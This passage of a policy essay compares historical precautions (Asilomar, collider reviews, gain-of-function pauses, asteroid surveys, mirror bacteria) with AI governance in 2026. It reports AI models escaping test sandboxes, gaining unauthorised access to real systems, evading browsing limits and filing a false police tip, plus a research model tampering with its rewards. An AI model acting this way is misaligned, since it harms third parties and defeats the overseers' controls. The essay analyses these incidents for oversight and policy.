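In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genetic material from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common laboratory bacterium. Other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed that part of the work. By 1974 it had become much easier to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms. That July Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the group. The group could not enforce this, but scientists appear to have complied.

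About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter safeguards for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The safeguards included sealed laboratories and bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued rules for the scientists it funded and prohibited the riskiest experiments. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted some of the work for several more months while a panel of residents studied it.

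Most researchers lost months, though some lost more. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria flew to a British military laboratory to meet the containment rules, but contamination ruined the experiment. The company Genentech succeeded that same year using synthetic DNA, which the rules restricted less. American regulators approved the product in 1982.

Scientists used the time to test the danger. NIH researchers put genetic material from a mouse tumour virus into weakened bacteria and exposed mice to them. In 1979 they reported that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, if they infected the mice at all. Officials had already begun to relax the rules, and by the early 1980s they had exempted most experiments. Morone and Woodhouse found in 1988 that thousands of experiments had caused no known health problems, and that the burden of proof had moved to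 the remaining critics. They noted that releasing altered organisms outdoors and growing them in industrial vats raised new questions.

### Particle colliders

The American particle collider that Johnson discusses belonged to Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. In 1999, before it started, someone asked in a letter to *Scientific American* whether it could destroy the Earth, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. The suspected danger was a particle of "strange matter" that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, perhaps years after the experiment. The physicists judged the collider safe, mainly because the Moon has survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

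Either the United States Department of Energy, which paid for the collider, or the laboratory could have stopped it. But by then they had almost finished building it, at a cost of around $600 million. A review cost very little, whereas abandoning the collider would have wasted most of that money. The collider started running in 2000 and ran for about 25 years. European physicists carried out similar reviews before starting the larger collider near Geneva, and an American court dismissed a lawsuit to stop that one.

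Johnson objects to the Brookhaven physicists' safety standard. They called their first limit on the risk, 1 in 10,000, "a comfortable margin of error". A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth equals more than 700,000 expected deaths. American agencies often regulate private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Johnson also notes that the laboratory later upgraded the collider without a new safety assessment. However, the limit was not the physicists' best estimate of the risk, and they relied on several arguments besides the model behind it.

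A sound calculation can also rest on a mistaken theory. The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that the chance of such a mistake can exceed the risk that scientists calculate. Suppose physicists put the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is wrong. If the risk would be 1 in 10,000 in that case, the total risk is about

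(1/1,000) × (1/10,000) = 1 in 10 million

That is a hundred times the physicists' figure. The designers of Castle Bravo made an error of this kind about lithium, and further calculations with the same assumptions would not have revealed it. An outside check can therefore be more useful than extra precision.

### Gain-of-function research

Some virologists alter viruses in ways that may make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. Critics call this *gain-of-function research* and fear that an altered virus could escape. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, reported that they had made a deadly bird flu virus spread between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused such work in January 2012, initially for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

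The American government paused its funding for certain studies of influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014, after its own laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu. The pause covered about twenty projects, though officials later exempted roughly half. It ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for the most dangerous proposals. Over the next four years, reviewers examined only three projects, and critics complained that the review's definition of dangerous research was too narrow.

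Experts could not agree even roughly on the risk. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each laboratory doing this work had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic in a year. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, calculated that a virus would escape from his laboratory and do so less than once in 30 billion years. The two sides also disagreed about what would be lost by restricting the research. Supporters said it helped governments watch for dangerous strains and prepare vaccines, while critics thought safer methods could provide most of the same knowledge.

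Covid-19 made the dispute political, because some people suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about its origin. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. In May 2025, just before it did, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. He also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and paused it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. NIH then suspended or questioned dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy, so the pause continued and its limits remained unclear to scientists.

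Funders can stop only the research they pay for. The American pauses did not bind private companies or foreign governments, although *Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that decisions by public agencies also influence privately funded scientists. Nobody can yet tell whether the pauses prevented an outbreak or delayed a useful discovery.

### Asteroids

Asteroids are a natural danger, so precaution meant looking for them early enough to act, not stopping research. In 1980 scientists proposed that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs, and in 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet leave Earth-sized marks on Jupiter. By then Congress had asked NASA to study the problem, and in 1998 NASA gave itself ten years to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across.

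The search cost only about $4 million a year in the late 2000s. NASA reached its target slightly late, around 2010, and none of the large asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of an impact by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across at 1 in 6,000 for an average century and 1 in 120,000 for the coming one. The second figure is lower because astronomers have found and ruled out about 95 percent of asteroids that size. The search showed that this century is safer than average, though it did not change any asteroid's path. If an asteroid had been on course to hit, the search would have given decades of warning.

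Smaller asteroids are harder to find. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but astronomers had found less than half by 2025. After an unexpected object about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured some 1,500 people, funding grew to more than $150 million a year. Part of the money paid for a 2022 test in which NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

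The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a country able to push asteroids away from the Earth might also learn to push one towards it. Finding asteroids carries much less of this risk than building the means to move them, so a government can search for them first, which gives it most of the benefit of early warning, and wait to see whether it needs to deflect any.

### Mirror bacteria

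Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the natural enemies of bacteria might not be able to control it. If it spread, it might be impossible to remove from the environment. The scientists called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and on funders not to support such work, unless strong evidence showed that the danger was not real.

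Some of the 38 had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, and Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work towards one. Still, restraint required little sacrifice overall. The scientists thought nobody could make a mirror bacterium for at least another decade, and no company depended on one for its sales. They also wanted chemists to continue making individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as medicines.

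The next decisions may be harder. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror bacteria, but scientists disagreed about how early in the process to stop. Some components that would help drug makers would also bring a mirror cell closer. The warning rests on biological reasoning and laboratory tests of mirror molecules because no mirror organism exists to study, and if the restraint holds, people may never learn how dangerous one would have been.

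### What the cases share

The cases differ in how much people gave up and in how well they can now judge the danger.

| Case | Who could act | Cost of caution | Evidence about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers and the agencies that funded them | Months of delay for most, plus special laboratories | Tests and long experience suggest that ordinary experiments are safe |
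| Colliders | Two laboratories and their government funders | Expert reviews, with no work given up | Cosmic rays provide strong evidence of safety |
| Gain-of-function research | Researchers and funders, but only for their own work | Years of delay for some projects | Experts disagree by enormous factors |
| Asteroids | Any government willing to pay | A few million dollars a year at first, later over $150 million | No large known asteroid threatens this century |
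| Mirror bacteria | A few laboratories and their funders | Little so far | Nobody has made one |

In every case except the asteroid surveys, a small number of specialists did the research, most of them with public money. Parson thinks such groups can discuss risks expertly and calmly, and a funder can impose a pause without a new law. Few people had built careers or businesses on the forbidden experiments, so few stood to lose much from the restraint. Governments had some of the same advantages when they negotiated the Montreal Protocol with a few chemical companies that could sell substitutes, but proposals to pace AI would restrain firms with far more money at stake.

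Restraint by scientists also does little to stop a government that wants a weapon. While biologists were debating safeguards at Asilomar, the Soviet Union, which had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, was secretly building up a programme to develop them. That programme later used genetic engineering, and Western funding agencies had no influence over it.

Parson is cautious about calling the research cases successes. He writes that when experts know so little, their risk assessments may serve a "ceremonial or ritualistic purpose", and going ahead may remain a gamble that happened to turn out well. The good outcomes can't settle whether it was a gamble, because even if recombinant DNA, the colliders and gain-of-function research had each carried a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a 51 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in all three.

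The mouse experiments and the cosmic-ray argument do more to answer his doubt than the years without a disaster, because they support the safety of gene splicing and colliders independently of that record. Gain-of-function research has no comparable test, so luck remains a plausible explanation for the lack of a disaster there. Later evidence also doesn't show that the original decisions were wise, since the people who made them did not have it.

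### Five strategies for averting catastrophe

Morone and Woodhouse found regulators using a system of five strategies that combine control in advance with learning from experience. All five areas they studied had parts of this system, and recombinant DNA research came closest to having all of it.

- Regulators protect against the worst outcomes, both by trying to prevent accidents and by limiting the damage if prevention fails. Sealed laboratories made an escape less likely, and weakened bacteria made it less harmful.
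- They err on the side of caution while they are uncertain, as NIH did when it began with strict rules and relaxed them later.
- They test for danger instead of waiting for an accident to reveal it, as with the mouse experiments.
- They set priorities, because they cannot study every risk equally. NASA applied the same idea when it searched for the largest asteroids first.
- They learn from experience and change the rules in either direction.

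These strategies answer much of Wildavsky's objection, because people keep trying new things and can drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. They also stay within Alexander's limit, since the early trials risk less. But regulators did not use all five strategies everywhere. Morone and Woodhouse thought regulators should have been more cautious about some risks and had missed a clear chance to set better priorities for at least one technology. The greenhouse effect, where averting the danger would mean changing central parts of everyday life, troubled Morone and Woodhouse most.

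## Advanced AI as a current test

The companies that build advanced AI have far more customers and money at stake than the biologists who met at Asilomar did. Their products also pose two kinds of danger. Chatbots have allegedly hurt people whose families can sue, and the most capable models might contribute to a catastrophe that has no victims yet. In 2025 and 2026, courts and governments treated these two dangers very differently.

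### Chatbots and their users

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let her pursue the claim that the app was a defective product. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his suicide.

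OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended chats, 13 months after Garcia sued and 21 months after her son died. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

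The companies and the families disagree about the cause. OpenAI told the Raines that ChatGPT had urged their son to seek help more than a hundred times, and that he had been at risk before he used it. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in distress without a chatbot, so no one can tell from a count of deaths among users how many the chatbot caused. But lawyers in a particular case can read the whole conversation, much as air crash investigators can listen to the cockpit recording.

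State governments then sued OpenAI too. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. It says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

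The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, asked seven companies in September 2025 how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. A year later it was investigating Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and OpenAI. CBS News (2026) wrote in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency needed no new law because it can already examine unfair or deceptive business practices.

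Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors once valued it at over $1 billion, but the winning bid for its platform in December was a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says that the service will keep running and that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. It had agreed in January to settle several families' lawsuits, but there may be too little money left to pay any remaining claims, as with other judgment-proof firms.

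All five steps of the corrective process took place in these cases, but only after people had died. The victims were identifiable, the companies had records of what the chatbots wrote, and parents could explain their loss to jurors and legislators.

### Laws on catastrophic risk

Nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened, so any rules to prevent one have to come from legislators. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that apply to the developers of the most powerful AI models. The laws identify these models partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

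| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Largest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
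| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10²⁵ operations | Test the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

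SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so in principle the law covers smaller disasters that could serve as warnings.

The two American laws work mainly through disclosure. Each company chooses its own safety standard and must keep to it, but does not need permission to train or release a model. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The European law goes further, because the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model.

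The American fines alone will deter few companies. Even the smallest developer subject to SB 53's main duties earns $1 million in less than 18 hours. A European fine could reach $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. The published frameworks may matter more than the fines, since a court could use them to decide what counted as reasonable care.

The American laws also have less political protection than the chatbot laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override many state AI laws but leave child-safety laws in place.

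### Small failures as warnings

People who trust that problems can be corrected after they occur expect smaller failures before any catastrophe. AI companies had several such failures in 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment. Its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, also hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for completing tasks.

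OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a contractor had left the connection open by mistake. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

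The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

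Anthropic made extensive changes within weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes them:

- It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.
- It built software that detects a model's attempt to escape from a test, blocks the action and alerts a person.
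- It asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment was sealed, and to tell the model plainly what it must not do.

Anthropic had moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in the year, but it admitted that this effort had overlooked tests, especially those run by outsiders.

Anthropic also looked for deeper causes. It had found that some training tasks required cheating or rewarded it. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10 percent of them as faulty. To learn what such faults could cause, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own rewards. The released models did not go as far in the same simulations. Morone and Woodhouse recommended this kind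 of deliberate testing.

The next report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four milder kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access code, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the actions had "minimal real-world impact", briefed the White House and suspended live internet access in all its internal tests.

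In one of these cases, in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Fortune (2026) reported the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

This record supports the view that small failures will come first. The failures harmed few people. One company's disclosure led another to search its own files, and the companies changed their methods within weeks. Airlines had no system for sharing such lessons until after the TWA crash of 1974. In September, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incidents.

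But people noticed the January incident only after seven months. Anthropic also said it already knew about the two faults it blamed for the July incidents. One was a tendency to explain away evidence that the internet connection was real, and the other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had described both in earlier reports on its models, but recognising them early had not been enough to remove them.

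The companies also made these disclosures largely by choice. SB 53 requires a report when a loss of control causes death or injury, or when a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Break-ins during a test that injured nobody would seem to fall outside this requirement. Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses would not cover most of them either, because an injured person would have to bring the case.

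The incidents are useful warnings about models that act without permission, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because in that case the model would be doing what its user asked.

### Whether the law can keep pace

Legislators need time to act on a warning, and AI companies now use their own models to build the next ones. METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

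METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On METR's main measure, which combines scores on many tests, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

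AI models can improve considerably before a new law takes effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect almost 19 months later. If Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025, they will have improved as much in those 19 months as they used to in about 32. At 1.4 times the old rate, the figure is about 25 months. The EU's AI Act took longer still. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

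A model that scores higher on tests is not necessarily more dangerous, and a well-written law can cover models that do not exist yet. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists three broad kinds of danger: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Legislators would not have to change the law for a new model that poses one of these dangers, but they would have to amend it to cover a different kind. The law also relies on companies to recognise and report a danger, and Anthropic's reports in 2026 show how hard that can be.

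Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, however, it gave a central estimate just below two and said it might plausibly have passed that figure (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

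METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. In early November, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thought Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

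Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose what was missing, which makes this arrangement better than the one for leaded petrol, where the industry paid for all the research for forty years. But a legislator who doubts the conclusions has little evidence to examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urges Congress to subpoena the full report. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.

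A second METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder for experts to measure as they improved.

### Proposals to slow down before a disaster

Some people in the AI industry want limits before a disaster happens. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic wrote in August that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to do this "as soon as possible". By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused parts of their work, but Axios observed that neither company was stopping. The model of the AI race predicts this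 behaviour when firms cannot rely on their rivals to slow down too.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as did Elon Musk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out what a law should contain. Leading developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer whose new model was much stronger than the last would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

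The three-month waiting period would address the acceleration that METR measured by interrupting the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. It would also give evaluators time to study each model before the next one arrived. But three months is far too short for a legislature to respond to their findings, so officials would already need the power to act.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, often by keeping out competitors. The suspicion has some basis. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford resident evaluators more easily than a new rival can, and Wildavsky warned that costly proofs of safety would leave a few large organisations in charge. But a wait between much stronger models would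 burden the leading companies most, because they build those models. Critics could test the charge against the eventual bill, which would look like protection from competition if it put heavy costs on small firms whose models were far behind. The charge would be harder to sustain if the bill applied only to the strongest models.

OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely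 possibilities, so a lower figure is better.

An agreed number would help companies cooperate, as knowing the threshold helped the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, but it has to measure the right thing. Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That could lead to more bad behaviour, since Anthropic had found that faults in this kind of training contributed disproportionately to it.

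The November 2026 elections made a law more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), reported that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that AI had decided few races, but that campaign groups favouring safety had done well and strong legislation had become much more likely. President Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto.

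Voters were thus worried mostly about harms they could see. Legislators could use that concern to pass rules on catastrophic risk as well, as Kefauver's staff used concern about thalidomide to pass a requirement that would not have stopped the drug. Legislators could instead satisfy voters with a law on chatbots and electricity bills that did not address catastrophic risk.

### Why institutions may have time to adapt

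The AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to change slowly, and think this will set the pace of AI's effects more than progress in the technology will.

The researchers use medicine as an example. AI may suggest new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. The researchers think a government could make trials faster without making them less safe. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who defend every existing rule and profession against change. In their view, institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

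Two of the three, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, developed the underlying idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world through years of investment and adjustment. They argued that in fields where mistakes can kill, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. If so, regulators will see problems in early uses before most hospitals or power companies depend on the technology.

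Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that test scores show how close AI is to taking over research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on most tests, which use tasks with easily checked answers, and its results on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers on their own, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR's estimate is consistent with this because it also concerns well-specified tasks.

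They propose a broad set of defences, of which making the models safe is only one. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not think society can rely on keeping them from people who would misuse them. They call resilience, which Wildavsky also favoured, the most neglected defence.

The obstacles slow careful people more than reckless ones, which weakens this argument. A criminal doesn't wait for approval before using a new system, as a hospital does. Harmful projects also meet obstacles, but AI may weaken the ones that depend on expertise, as Clancy warned.

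### Why safer models may not make a safer world

Nielsen also looks beyond the models, but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. *Alignment* is work to make AI systems do what people intend and refuse what they should not do. Nielsen argues that most of this work is market-supplied safety, and that it brings dangerous abilities closer by making AI more useful.

He supports this with some history. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned racial slurs from its users and became a public embarrassment. Researchers later developed *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, the media and governments to accept. ChatGPT's success then helped start the race towards superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who developed the method, has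 written about whether it did more harm than good, and Nielsen found his essay thoughtful but unconvincing.

Nielsen's deeper objection is that making a model behave well does little to contain the knowledge behind it. A team led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained a freely available model for a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Nielsen thinks that anyone could undo this by training the model on those viruses, and that drug developers have a legitimate reason to do so because some gene therapies use them. Armies and intelligence agencies will also want models with fewer restrictions.

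He compares an aligned model to a safe match. Cities became safer from fire because people changed buildings, materials and laws, not because of better matches. He calls the equivalent work for AI "external alignment", and says it is slower, more expensive and less rewarded by the market than work on the models. Companies therefore train more and more people to improve their models, while too few people work on defences outside them.

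Nielsen accepts that uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster, but says that control is necessary and not enough. His colleague Steve Byrnes raised the case of a single superintelligent system coming to dominate the world, where its alignment would matter more than anything else. Nielsen answers that alignment would still get plenty of work because companies want it, so one more person can usually do more good elsewhere. He recommends work on governance, defence or a slowdown, and asks whether a project makes AI companies more powerful or builds ability across the rest of society. He admits that he does not see a complete path to safety this way.

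The events of 2026 give Nielsen's argument mixed support. Anthropic paused some training until it had better monitoring, then resumed most of it. Safety work helped development continue, as he would expect, but it also reduced the chance that the next model would break into someone's computer. Without that work, Anthropic might have paused for longer or gone ahead with less protection. Nielsen's claim that alignment has increased the overall danger depends on the longer pause being more likely, and he has no measurement of that.

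He may also expect too much of the market in some cases. Anthropic knew about its models' faults before the July incidents and had not removed them, despite strong commercial reasons to do so. Some alignment problems may be too difficult, or too rare in ordinary use, for the market to solve in time.

### What would favour each view

Both sides want stronger defences outside the models, so more work on vaccines or computer security would not show which side is right. A few years without a catastrophe would not show this either, because Nielsen expects AI to bring great benefits in the short term and expects people who worry about catastrophe to keep seeming wrong for some time.

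Open-ended research is a better test. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment regularly with newer models. If expert reviewers keep rejecting the papers while test scores rise, their account of a lasting bottleneck will look stronger. If reviewers begin to accept them, and METR finds that progress is speeding up further, legislators will probably have much less time to act than Kapoor and colleagues expect.

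Researchers could also compare how fast dangers and defences spread. They would record when a leading model first showed a dangerous ability, when a freely available model matched it, and when most of the people at risk had protection. Suppose a free model can find serious flaws in hospital software nine months after a leading model first could, and hospitals need two years from that first date to repair their systems. The hospitals would be exposed for 15 months. If this period of exposure shrank or disappeared from one ability to the next, institutions would be keeping up. If it grew, there would be more reason to share Nielsen's fear, even if nobody had yet used the ability to do serious harm.

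Researchers could use controlled trials to study the same question in biology without creating anything dangerous. They could give one group of beginners an AI model without its restrictions and another group only the internet, then ask both to carry out harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed to build biological weapons. If the first group did no better, the lack of practical skill would still be a barrier. If it did much better, AI would have removed some of the protection that has made such weapons hard to build.

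Historians or officials with access to company records could test Nielsen's claim that alignment work speeds up the danger by checking what developers did after solving a safety problem. If developers usually released stronger models sooner than planned, he would be right. If their schedules hardly changed and their models caused fewer incidents, the work would have made people safer, at least until someone removed the restrictions.
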